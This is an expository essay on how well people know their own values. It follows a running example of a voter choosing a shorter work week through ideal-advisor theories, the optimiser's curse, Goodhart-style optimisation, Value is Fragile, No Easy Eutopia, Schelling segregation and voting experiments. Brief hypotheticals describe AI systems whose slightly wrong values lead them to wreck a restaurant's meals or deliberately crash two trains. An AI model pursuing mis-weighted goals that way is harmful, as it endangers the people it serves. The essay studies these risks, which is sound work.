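Railton's version avoids some of this, because the advisor gives advice for Mara as she is and needn't share her tastes. But Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the advisor can't want Mara to want something if it would be irrational for Mara to want it. Mara must be able to acquire the desire rationally, which limits the advisor to what she could reliably convey to Mara. If Paul is right that nobody can convey in advance what parenthood is like, the advisor couldn't either.

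Some versions require less. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. For her vote, Mara needs an advisor who understands a few ways of organising work, not the lives of the monk and the comedian. This makes the advisor easier to imagine, but the order in which she experienced those few lives could still affect how she compared them.

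### Why idealise?

In his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch asked a more basic question: why go by the wishes of an improved advisor rather than by what Mara wants now? If Mara wants to know the time, she has reason to replace the battery in her watch, because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. But if the watch *made* it whatever time it showed, any reading would be right, and she would have no reason to replace the battery. Enoch argues that ideal-advisor theories resemble the second case, because they hold that the advisor's wishes make things good for Mara and that there is no independent fact for those wishes to match.

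One answer is that the improved version gives more plausible results, as it does with the pineapple. Enoch replies that many theories could give plausible results, and that a theory needs some further reason behind it. Another answer is that people trust their desires more when they are better informed. Enoch thinks this is because people assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to get right. But he accepts that his argument doesn't work against someone who openly proposes to revise what people ordinarily mean by value. Sobel points out that many of the leading defenders had proposed such a revision.

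Sobel also thinks Enoch has missed the obvious reason. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we would have her rinse her mouth between tastings, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. We would do this so that she tastes what each flavour is really like, not because we already think the answer should be vanilla. How each flavour tastes is a fact about the ice cream, independent of her preference, but her preference still decides which is best for her. In the same way, if Mara wants a three-day week that she falsely imagines to be restful, her desire isn't really for the three-day week as it is.

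Sobel adds that nobody rigging the theory to give convenient answers would have chosen an advisor whose wishes are so hard to discover. Enoch was not convinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer gives a good reason to correct mistakes about what an option is like, but it helps less when someone knows what the options are like and is still torn. Mara could know exactly how it feels to have a free Wednesday and to be needed at work, and still not know which to give up. Perhaps the advisor could think for longer, or be calmer or more sympathetic, but we can't learn from a better forecast which of these changes to make.

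### What Fred would want

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more detailed proposal while considering what goal people should give to an extremely powerful AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is really in box B, so someone who hands him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

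This is a very small change to Fred. Yudkowsky also asks what people would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.

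Yudkowsky has three terms for what can go wrong as the changes get larger. *Spread* is unpredictability in the result, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is conflict among his wishes, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He would accept at once that he wants box B, but he might need years of study to understand other conclusions, and he would never understand some of them.

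In one version of the story, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He couldn't say how to build one, and learning enough to say might lead him to give up most of his current beliefs. Different courses of study might also lead him to different answers. But Fred can already be said to have some relevant wishes, because he wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is. His case is much like that of de Font-Reaulx's scorpion.

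For humanity as a whole, the AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would give more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak, muddled ones. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be quicker to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop rather than guess.

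He was describing his views as of May 2004, and he was cautious about applying the idea between people. He thought someone helping a friend shouldn't go beyond conclusions the friend would readily accept. If Mara's brother hears all her arguments and still disagrees, she can't vote for the three-day week on his behalf and claim it is what he really wants.

### Many possible advisors

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is attracted to the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value, but he doubts that there is a single right way to idealise her. Suppose a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad arguments. A woman who cares about others learns that it would change her too. Should her idealised version have read it? She could see the novel as a kind of brainwashing or as opening people's eyes. If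 she reads it, she will take the second view, but that doesn't show the view is correct.

Full information doesn't settle such cases. Carlsmith thinks what a person ends up valuing may depend on the order in which she learns things, even if she eventually learns them all. She also has to resolve conflicts between her values, and if facts alone can't determine what she should value, more facts won't resolve those conflicts. A version of her with complete information might be so unlike her that she couldn't understand its wishes. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a mind the size of a galaxy, urging him to give up a world of happy puppies for something he has no concept of.

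She could choose the method by her present attitudes, so that her ideal version is whichever one she would trust today. But she may be as torn about whom to trust as she is about everything else. She might also trust a method that would shut her off from evidence, and then nothing could correct her. If she lets her improved self choose the method, her reasoning is circular, like that of a committee that tries to pick the best voting system by using the best voting system. The improved self's approval of how it came about isn't enough, because a brainwashed person might also approve of how she was changed.

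None of this would matter for an agent with a complete and consistent ranking. Carlsmith observes that if a person's values were written down somewhere inside her, we could read them off and would not need to ask what an ideal version of her would want. That is the stronger reading of perfect self-knowledge. Philosophers turn to ideal advisors because people's actual desires are incomplete and conflict with one another. The advisor therefore has to supply part of the ranking, and different advisors may supply different parts.

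Nobody can run these idealisations, so we don't know how much their results would differ. In the experiments on prices, an accidental first number affected later answers, but pricing a keyboard is very different from reflecting carefully for years. Carlsmith allows that many idealised versions of a person might agree, or at least agree about what to avoid. Where they still disagree, he thinks the person can treat them as advisors and decide how far to follow each one. She would then partly create her values as well as discover them.

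Suppose one ideal Mara spends a year on a hospital ward and then a year in her garden, while another does the same things in the opposite order. Both end up knowing the same facts, and both would reject a three-day week in which patients die for lack of nurses. The real Mara could take that as good advice. But one might favour a three-day week that hospitals can cope with, while the other favours a four-day week. If neither has made a mistake, Mara can't choose between the two weeks by asking which adviser is the true ideal.

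## Which values hold when there is far more of what they ask for

Mara's two ideal advisors both valued free time, but one favoured four free days a week and the other three, so they disagreed about what the fourth day would add. People usually say what they value without saying how much more of it they would want. How much more they would want hardly matters when they choose between amounts close to what they already have, but it can decide the choice when the amounts are much larger.

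### Growing, levelling off and turning over

Some values keep growing as the amount of the valued thing increases. If Mara gives money to vaccinate children, and each child matters equally to her, the value of x vaccinations is v(x) = x. Other values grow more and more slowly but never stop. Going from £1,000 to £2,000 in savings may matter as much to her as going from £10,000 to £20,000. Each doubling then adds the same amount of value, so v(x) = log x.

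Other values level off. A household badly needs drinking water, but once the taps run reliably, a bigger supply adds almost nothing. One formula with this shape is v(x) = 10(1 − e^(−x/10)), where e is about 2.718. It rises quickly at first, then approaches 10 without reaching it.

Something good can also become bad as the amount of it grows. Soup needs some salt, but too much ruins it. If the value of an amount x is v(x) = x − x²/20, the value rises until x is 10, falls back to zero at 20 and is negative after that.

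| Amount x | Grows: x | Levels off: 10(1 − e^(−x/10)) | Turns over: x − x²/20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 9.8 | −40.0 |

Like the two rules for Mara's free days, these values are hard to tell apart at one or two units but clearly different at 40.

A value that grows passes the test of amount. One that levels off passes too, but only in that Mara wouldn't mind having more. Going from 20 units to 40 adds 1.2 points, so she would soon have no reason to give anything up for more. A value that turns over fails the test beyond its best point, as "less work is better" seemed to do somewhere below eight hours a week.

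### What people ask for in a perfect world

*How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who could have any amount of a good thing would choose the maximum, as they would if they always wanted more of what they value. The first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions, and the second had 5,650 in 27. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. They also gave their ideal IQ and how long they would want to live.

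Most people didn't ask for the maximum, and their ideals were mostly around 70 to 80 out of 100. In the first study, more than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose complete happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, where 100 is average and the questionnaire labelled 160 "exceptionally gifted". Half the participants wanted to live to 90 or less. When they imagined a pill that would keep them young for ever, the median ideal lifespan rose only to 120, and 29.3% wanted to live for ever.

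People asked for less in places that Hornsey and colleagues call holistic, where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism has had the most influence.

| | Holistic cultures | Other cultures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average ideal for oneself, first study (0–100) | 74.4 | 80.0 |
| Average ideal for oneself, second study (0–100) | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| Median ideal lifespan, both studies | 85 | 90 |
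| Median ideal lifespan with eternal youth, both studies | 100 | 150 |

The researchers think people in these cultures expect good and bad to come together, expect things to keep changing, and see themselves as part of a group, but they didn't measure whether the participants thought this way. Another possible explanation is that people in some Asian countries avoid the ends of rating scales. But the difference in lifespans was large, and participants wrote in those answers rather than choosing them from a scale. The Philippines and Indonesia, which are Asian but not holistic by this definition, also had two of the four highest averages in the second study.

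These answers count against the idea that people always want more, but they don't show whether someone who chose 80 for freedom thinks 100 would be worse or just no better. The wording matters too, since 100 for happiness meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". A person might reject that because she would want to grieve at her mother's funeral, which reflects her view of love more than her view of how much happiness is enough. The numbers printed beside the IQ question may also have anchored people's answers.

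Participants also rated their ideal society on qualities such as morality, equality and technology. In the first study, the average ratings were in the low seventies, with no reliable difference between the two kinds of culture. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that people may have found a perfect society more abstract and harder to define than a perfect life of their own. If so, the ratings of society, which Mara needs for her vote, are the least informative about what people would want.

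### Small mistakes and wide choices

Suppose the value of free time to Mara rises and then falls, as in the last column of the first table, but she thinks it keeps rising. If she can choose between one unit and two, she rightly takes two. If she can choose any amount up to 40, she takes 40, expecting a value of 40 but getting −40. The same mistaken belief did no harm when she could only choose between one unit and two.

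A wide choice isn't dangerous in itself. Suppose Mara's estimate of how much she would value a world is never wrong by more than one point. The world she picks may be one point worse than she estimates, and the best world one point better, so she loses at most two points by trusting her estimates, whether she chooses among ten worlds or a billion. She can lose more than this from a wider choice only if it includes worlds that she misjudges by more than one point.

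It might, for two reasons. If her errors are random, a longer list is more likely to include a large error. And if the list goes beyond what she has lived through, she may be systematically wrong, as she was about the 40 units.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that someone who picks whichever option looks best should expect to be disappointed, even if her errors in judging the options are random.

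Suppose Mara estimates the value of three plans that are all really worth 0 to her. Her estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of one point. If she picks the plan with the highest estimate, she will expect 0.85 points on average and be disappointed by that amount, although none of her estimates was biased before she chose.

She is less disappointed on average when the plans' true values are further apart. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler calculated that if the three true values are one point apart, her average disappointment is 0.54 and she picks the best plan 73% of the time. If they are three points apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

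*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that this happens in general. Call the plan Mara picks K and the plan that is really best M. M is worth at least as much as K, and K looks at least as good as M, or she would not have picked it. Therefore:

(true value of K) − (estimate of K) ≤ (true value of M) − (estimate of M)

The right-hand side is zero on average, because her estimate of M is as likely to be too high as too low. So the left-hand side is zero or negative on average. It is zero only if she is certain to pick the best plan.

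Now suppose the plans' true values and her errors each follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Her estimates then have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.414. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.539 standard deviations above the middle, so her estimate for the best-looking of ten plans averages 1.539 × 1.414 = 2.18. Half the variation in her estimates comes from real differences between plans and half from error, so on average that plan is worth half her estimate, or 1.09.

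| Number of plans | How good the best-looking one looks | What it is worth | What the best one is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With 1,000 plans to choose from, Mara is disappointed by 2.29 points instead of 1.09. But the plan she chooses is also worth 2.29 points instead of 1.09, and a random pick would be worth 0 on average. In this case, a wider choice leaves her better off even though it makes her forecasts less accurate.

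She can avoid the disappointment by halving every estimate before she chooses. This works when her errors are all about the same size, and it doesn't change which plan looks best. When the errors differ in size, she should reduce the less certain estimates more, which can change which plan looks best. Suppose the four-day week looks worth 2 to her, with an error variance of 1, and the three-day week, which she knows less about, looks worth 3, with an error variance of 3. She should multiply each estimate by 1/(1 + error variance). The four-day week is then worth 2 × ½ = 1 and the three-day week 3 × ¼ = 0.75, so she should prefer the four-day week. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a version for choosing among the results of experiments.

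The correction works only if Mara knows how much the plans really differ and how large her errors are. If she thinks the plans differ more than they do, she will correct too little and still be disappointed on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes another method, in which she would choose a plan using one set of estimates and predict its result using a second, independent set. But if Mara just thinks the plans through again next week, she may well forget the same things, and then the second set would not be independent.

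### When more choice makes things worse

A wider choice harms Mara only if something else also goes wrong. For example, her errors might be largest for the worlds that look best. Suppose one plan in every thousand has a flaw she can't see, so it looks worth 10 but is really worth −10. The other plans are like those in the table above. If she chooses among ten plans, the chance that at least one is flawed is only 1%, and her choice is worth 0.98 on average. If she chooses among 1,000, the chance is 63%. She picks a flawed plan nearly every time one is on the list, so her choice is worth about −5.5 on average, much less than if she had picked at random.

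The −10 is invented, but we have reason to expect errors like this. If someone thinks more free time is always better, the worlds that look best to her are the ones with the most free time, which are also the furthest from anything she has experienced.

She may also leave out something she values. Suppose she divides 100 hours a week between time to herself and time with other people, and a week's value to her is the two numbers multiplied together. She starts with 20 hours to herself and 80 with others, which is worth 1,600, and she has noticed only that she wants more time to herself. As she moves towards 50 hours of each, the value rises to 2,500, and she seems to have been right. If she carries on, it falls to 900 at 90 hours to herself and to 0 at 100. Leaving out company did no harm at first, but it became ruinous because the two competed for the same hours and she didn't stop at 50.

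Even if she listed everything she cares about, she could still go badly wrong by misjudging the trade-offs. *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a post from Dovetail Research, gives the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives the number of meals too much weight, it may spend the whole budget on cheap ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

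In another example from the post, people want an AI system to set two railway switches. They value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last one makes two trains crash. The system gives the first three settings the same values but gives the crash a 1, so it chooses the crash even though it agrees with people on three of the four settings.

The post also proves that such cases are always possible when outcomes vary continuously. However rarely one set of values differs noticeably from another, it could still rank the other's worst outcome as the best. But the proof shows only that such sets of values exist, and the post acknowledges that the ones it constructs are not natural. It also notes that a guarantee of closeness for every outcome would exclude the worst cases, for the same reason that Mara could lose no more than two points, but nobody could check every outcome.

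*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a post about mistaken goals in AI, distinguishes two meanings of the claim that pursuing slightly wrong values hard leads to disaster. The first is that for every wrong goal, some amount of effort is dangerous. The second is that a single amount of effort is dangerous for all wrong goals. If only the first is true, Mara might be safe in practice, because the dangerous amount could be far more than a referendum could bring about.

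### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that a future controlled by a mind far more powerful than ours could be almost worthless even if that mind had all human values but one. His main example is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except this one might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

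In another example, the mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, when it has done neither. In a third, the mind makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this is possible.

He claims only that more than one value is like this, not that every loss would be fatal. He would welcome a future unlike the present, with a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand, and says this is what happens "if things go right". But he thinks it would happen only if something that cared about variety and discovery brought it about.

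The boredom example depends on whether something loses value as a person gets more of it. Suppose a concert is worth 10 points to Mara and a walk is worth 9, and she has 100 evenings to fill. If concerts keep their full value, the best plan is 100 concerts. If each concert is worth a little less than the one before, she will soon prefer a walk, and the best plan is a mixture. So Mara can list everything she values and still end up with Yudkowsky's repetitive future if she assumes that the hundredth concert would be as good as the first.

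People can easily miss this about themselves. Mara would probably not think to list "not the same evening for ever" among her values, because she has never considered a life in which every evening would be the same.

There are several objections to Yudkowsky's claim. His examples depend on a mind pursuing its goals to the extreme. If it made only moderate improvements, similar values would often lead to similar choices, and it might never reach the point where the missing value mattered. Some values are also easy to satisfy. If the mind cared even slightly about what others wanted, it might leave them enough to live well, since a small share of a galaxy is still a lot. And a person who cares mainly about preventing suffering wouldn't think an empty or repetitive future had lost nearly everything, because it would contain no suffering.

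Yudkowsky also says that the full defence of his claim draws on about three-quarters of the posts he had written on the same blog. The essay on its own makes it plausible that some values are essential, but it gives no way to tell which ones, or how likely a future is to lose them.

### Ten things at 80%

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a world that seems wonderful could fall far short of the best one people could achieve. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with no war, little animal suffering and a restored natural world. Many people would think this world close to the best possible.

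Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future society could contain a serious moral flaw that its inhabitants didn't notice. In past societies that kept slaves, even the victims often didn't see that slavery was wrong. A future society might similarly mistreat conscious digital beings.

It might also have the wrong idea of what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think only good experiences matter, while others think friendship, knowledge and achievement matter in themselves. The disagreement makes little practical difference at present, because the things people think worth having usually make them feel better too. But a very advanced society could create beings that felt constant bliss but had no friends or knowledge. Mara has never had to choose between having friends and having the pleasure they give her, so she may not know how much she cares about each.

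Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, which would explain how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose there are ten factors and a world achieves 80% of the best possible level on each. If the factors are multiplied, that world is worth 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the best world, rather than the 80% it would be worth if they were averaged. With multiplication, a world would need to reach about 93% on every factor to be worth half as much as the best one.

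A single failure matters even more. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. They compare this to a person with good relationships, meaningful work and enough money, but also severe chronic pain. Her life may be much closer to an ordinary one than to the best lives today.

The product model assumes that the factors vary fairly independently. But a peaceful society that does well on freedom may tend to do well on happiness and diversity too, which would make high scores on everything more common than if the factors were independent. The model also treats every factor as essential, although people can often make up for less of one thing with more of another. If only two of the ten factors are essential and the other eight can be averaged into a third, a world with 80% of everything is worth 0.8 × 0.8 ×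 0.8, or 51%.

The 11% also depends on how we measure value. If we take the tenth root of the product, the world with 80% of everything is worth 80% instead of 11%. Both formulas rank all possible worlds in the same order and differ only in how they rank gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value as decision theorists do, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A world worth 11% is therefore worse than a gamble with a 12% chance of the best future and an 88% chance of extinction. Someone who prefers that world to the gamble doesn't value worlds in this way, even if she agrees that every factor is essential.

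Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They add that a person might hope for the better gamble and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

### Can a good world be easy to reach?

A person whose values level off early, so that more of what she wants soon adds little, holds a version of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing" liberalism. On this view, a world of plenty where people are free to live as they like is at least half as good as the best future. They call a view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as that good.

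They argue that most plausible views are fussy. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a utopia confined to our galaxy achieves only about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value levels off for the universe as a whole, humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice this view is like the first.

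The remaining views hold that the value of what *humanity* does levels off. On these views, it matters how goods and bads combine. Suppose we measure them separately, each with its own ceiling, and one solar system of happy people gets halfway to the ceiling for goods. By the same measure, one solar system of misery gets halfway to the ceiling for bads. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars could then lose half its value because of what happened around one of them.

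If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling, the view becomes easygoing. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness to balance it would be as bad as extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make it great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe. They also think that on such views extinction may be preferable, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a good one.

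Their argument covers only views that can rank every pair of futures, even under uncertainty, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption. Someone with values like those of the migrant choosing between freedom and security might see many very different futures as good and none as best. She could still reject the terrible ones, but it would make no sense to ask what percentage of the best future she had achieved.

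A small percentage is also easy to misread. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse warned that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow. Our own world with all its pain removed might be such a future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which futures are morally best, whereas Mara asks which ones she would want. If she is like most of the people Hornsey and colleagues surveyed, she wants much less than the maximum of many things in her own life, which makes a world she would be content with easier to reach. But those people considered happiness, freedom and health one at a time, so they did not say how they would feel about a world with 80% of each, or one with everything except friends.

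Mara could ask herself that by imagining, for each thing she cares about, a three-day week that lacked it completely, and seeing whether she would still want the rest. She might find that she could do without travel, but that free days without company would be worth very little to her. She would then know to check, before she votes, whether her friends would have the same days off, which depends on how everyone else arranges their week.

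## What happens when everyone acts on the same preferences

Mara's friends would have to choose their free days too. Suppose Mara would take Wednesdays because she loves swimming in an empty pool, and it's nearly empty then. She is right about what she loves, but if a few hundred people in her town love the same thing and get Wednesdays off too, the pool will be full. The crowd is an equilibrium effect, a result that appears only after other people have adjusted their behaviour to a change. Like the Danish nurses, the swimmers couldn't have foreseen it by examining their own preferences.

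Mara might have guessed it if she had known what the others wanted. But sometimes people could know everyone's preferences exactly and still be surprised by the result.

### Seventy people along a road

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling gives an example of this that anyone can repeat with pencil and paper. He writes down 35 pluses and 35 zeros in random order to represent people from two groups who live along a road. Each person's neighbours are the four people on either side of her. She is content if at least half of these eight belong to her own group, and she doesn't mind if all of them do. People near the ends of the road have fewer neighbours but also want at least half to be from their own group.

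Starting from the left, each discontented person moves to the nearest place where half her neighbours would be like her, and squeezes in between two others. If she has become content by the time her turn comes, she stays. Anyone who becomes discontented along the way gets a turn in the next round. Nobody tries to guess what the others will do. The road begins like this:

0 + 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 +

The plus in second place has only one other plus among her five neighbours. She moves right, past six people, and stops between the eighth and the ninth:

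0 0 0 0 + + 0 **+** + 0 0 +

Two of the four people on each side of her are now pluses, so she is content. But her old neighbours have lost a plus and her new ones have gained one, which may change whether they are content.

At the start, 26 of the 70 people are discontented. After the first round, eight others are discontented. After the second, everyone is content, and the road consists of six solid blocks of 6 to 16 people. Of all the neighbours people have, 81.5% belong to their own group, though everyone would have been content with half. Thirty people have no neighbours from the other group.

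The rules allowed other results. Everyone would also have been content if pluses and zeros had alternated all along the road. But people move to places where their own group is already fairly common, which makes those places more attractive to that group and less attractive to the other.

Everyone on Schelling's road ends up content, so the result is a disappointment only if people would have liked a mixed neighbourhood. If they would, as long as they weren't outnumbered, only 40 of the 70 get what they want. Someone in the middle of a block may move towards its edge to have a few neighbours from the other group, but she won't move past the edge because she would be outnumbered there, so the blocks survive. Later simulations found that people can end up separated even when everyone's first choice is a neighbourhood that is half and half.

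### When mild preferences separate people

Schelling also tried a checkerboard with some empty squares, where each person has up to eight neighbours. When people wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like them, they ended up with fewer than 1.5 neighbours from their own group for each one from the other. When they wanted half, they ended up with four or more. Most of this increase came as the share they wanted rose from about 35% to 50%. A person could therefore know her wishes well enough for any ordinary purpose, but not precisely enough to predict whether they would lead to a mixed town or a divided one.

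He also set an upper limit, so that people moved if too many of their neighbours were like them. Many more people had to move before everyone settled, and empty patches formed within crowded areas, although nobody had a preference for empty space.

More tolerance doesn't always produce more mixing, either. *Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1969) describes a neighbourhood that 100 white and 100 black people can enter or leave. The most tolerant members of each group accept two people of the other colour for each one of their own, the middle person accepts one, and the least tolerant accepts none. The neighbourhood ends up entirely white or entirely black, because whichever group gets ahead attracts more of its own members and drives out the other. But if the 60 least tolerant people in each group refuse to live with the other group at all, a stable mixture of 40 white and 40 black people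 becomes possible, because those who stay away no longer add to their group's numbers and help drive the other group out.

These models leave out the histories of real neighbourhoods. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of online research notes, praises the model for explaining how people can produce outcomes that nobody wants, but says it doesn't explain how racial segregation arose in America. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, but he didn't claim that they mattered less than individual preferences. Surveys find that most Americans would like more mixed neighbourhoods than they have, which fits his model but also other explanations.

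His road still shows how revealed preferences can mislead. An observer who saw only the six blocks would probably conclude that the two groups couldn't stand each other.

### Getting ahead of everyone else

A quiet pool is a pleasant place to spend a day off, but if everyone has the same day off, the pool gets crowded and people get in each other's way. Other goods lose their value when everyone has them because their value lies in having more than other people. The economist Fred Hirsch compared pursuing these goods to standing on tiptoe in a crowd. One person who does it sees better, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable.

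In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway reported a survey of 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both worlds. About half chose the $50,000, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead. Respondents cared much less about rank when choosing between two weeks of holiday while others had one, and four weeks while others had eight.

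People's answers about imaginary worlds may differ from what they would choose in real life, and people at Harvard may not be typical in how they feel about rank. But if Mara is like these people, a pay cut would hurt her less if everyone took it, because she would keep her place in the income ranking, and her free time would still be worth having. She could then sensibly turn down three days at 60% pay for herself but vote for the same terms for everybody.

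Rank can also make people work longer than any of them would like. Suppose Mara and her colleague Tom both work four days a week and want the same promotion, which is worth 4 points to each of them. Whoever works more gets it, and a coin toss decides a tie. Each would lose 1 point by working a fifth day.

If Mara and Tom both work four days, each has an even chance of the 4-point promotion, and that chance is worth 2 points. If only Mara works five, she gets the promotion but loses 1 point for the extra day, so she ends up with 3 and Tom gets 0. If both work five, each gets 2 − 1 = 1. Each does better by working the fifth day whatever the other does, so they both work it and get 1 point instead of 2. A law limiting everyone to four days would leave them both better off, but they would have to see this when they voted to know to support it.

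### Voting for the worse game

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, tested whether people foresee how a policy will change everyone's behavior. They had students at Berkeley and Brown play one of two games in pairs for money. In both games, each player either cooperates or defects. The second game is the same as the first, except that it taxes cooperating by 1 point and defecting by 4.

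| What the players do | Your points without the tax | Your points with the tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 | 2 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax lowers the points in every row. But without it, a player always gets 2 more points by defecting, so two players who follow their own interests get 5 each. With the tax, a player always gets 1 more point by cooperating, so the two players get 8 each. The game without the tax is a prisoner's dilemma, like Mara and Tom's race for promotion.

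The students played one game for five rounds and then chose which game to play for the next five, either by majority vote or by following the choice of one randomly picked person. Of the 528 who chose, 53.6% wanted the game without the tax, though players did better with it. When a computer randomly assigned games to students who had started without the tax, they cooperated in 92% of their choices with the tax and 16% without it. In groups that chose their own game, players averaged 7.74 points a round with the tax and 5.90 without it.

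A result so close to half might suggest that people were guessing, but their expectations about other players tell against that. A player who follows her own interests cooperates under the tax and defects without it. If b is the chance that the other player cooperates without the tax and c is the chance with it, she can expect these points:

without the tax: 5 + 6b

with the tax: 2 + 6c

She should therefore choose the tax if she expects it to raise cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. The tax raised cooperation by 76 points, but students who had started without it expected an average increase of 35 points. Those who expected the smallest change were the most likely to reject the tax.

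To test whether these expectations caused the votes, Dal Bó and colleagues ran another experiment with 192 students and showed them how some earlier players had behaved. Half saw a pair of groups in which 50% had cooperated in each game. The rest saw a pair in which 17% had cooperated without the tax and 83% with it. Of the students who saw the first pair, 76% chose the worse game, compared with about 42% of those who saw the second. Experience also helped. When 120 people voted before each of the last five rounds, the share choosing the worse game fell from 50.8% to 28.3%.

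Dislike of the word "tax" doesn't seem to explain the mistake, and neither does attachment to a familiar game. Other students started with the better game and heard about a subsidy instead of a tax, and half of them voted to leave that game. Dal Bó and colleagues also estimated from the pattern of votes that about a third of people hadn't foreseen that they themselves would play differently in the other game. The estimate is imprecise, but if it is right, some people fail to predict even their own behaviour under new rules, although they know exactly what they want, which in this case is money.

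Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, looked for reforms that such voters would accept. In their experiment, only 27.5% voted for a beneficial tax, but 70% voted for a different policy designed to appeal even to people who expect others to carry on as before. So a good reform can win without voters getting better at forecasting, and presumably a bad one can too. For example, a shorter working week in hospitals looks like a pure gain to anyone who assumes that the wards will stay as they are.

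### "What if everyone did that?"

People do take scale into account, though. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied how people judge acts that are harmful only if many people do them. In one of their stories, a new hook catches more fish. One person can use it harmlessly, but if everyone who fished in the lake used it, the fish would die out. People were more likely to think it wrong for one man to use the hook when many others wanted to use it too, although his own hook did no more damage. According to MIT News, children as young as four can reason this way.

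The philosopher Immanuel Kant made a similar question into a test of right and wrong. He held that people should act only on a principle that they could want to be a universal law. His best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he doesn't intend to. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his plan would no longer work.

The test is notoriously sensitive to how people describe their actions. "I'll play tennis on Sunday morning, when everyone else is at church" fails because the courts would be full if everyone did it, yet there is nothing wrong with it. Becoming a nurse also seems to fail, since people would starve if everyone did it. And a bad act may pass if the description is narrow enough. A fare dodger could allow free travel to anyone with exactly his name, height and birthday, and the railway would lose almost nothing.

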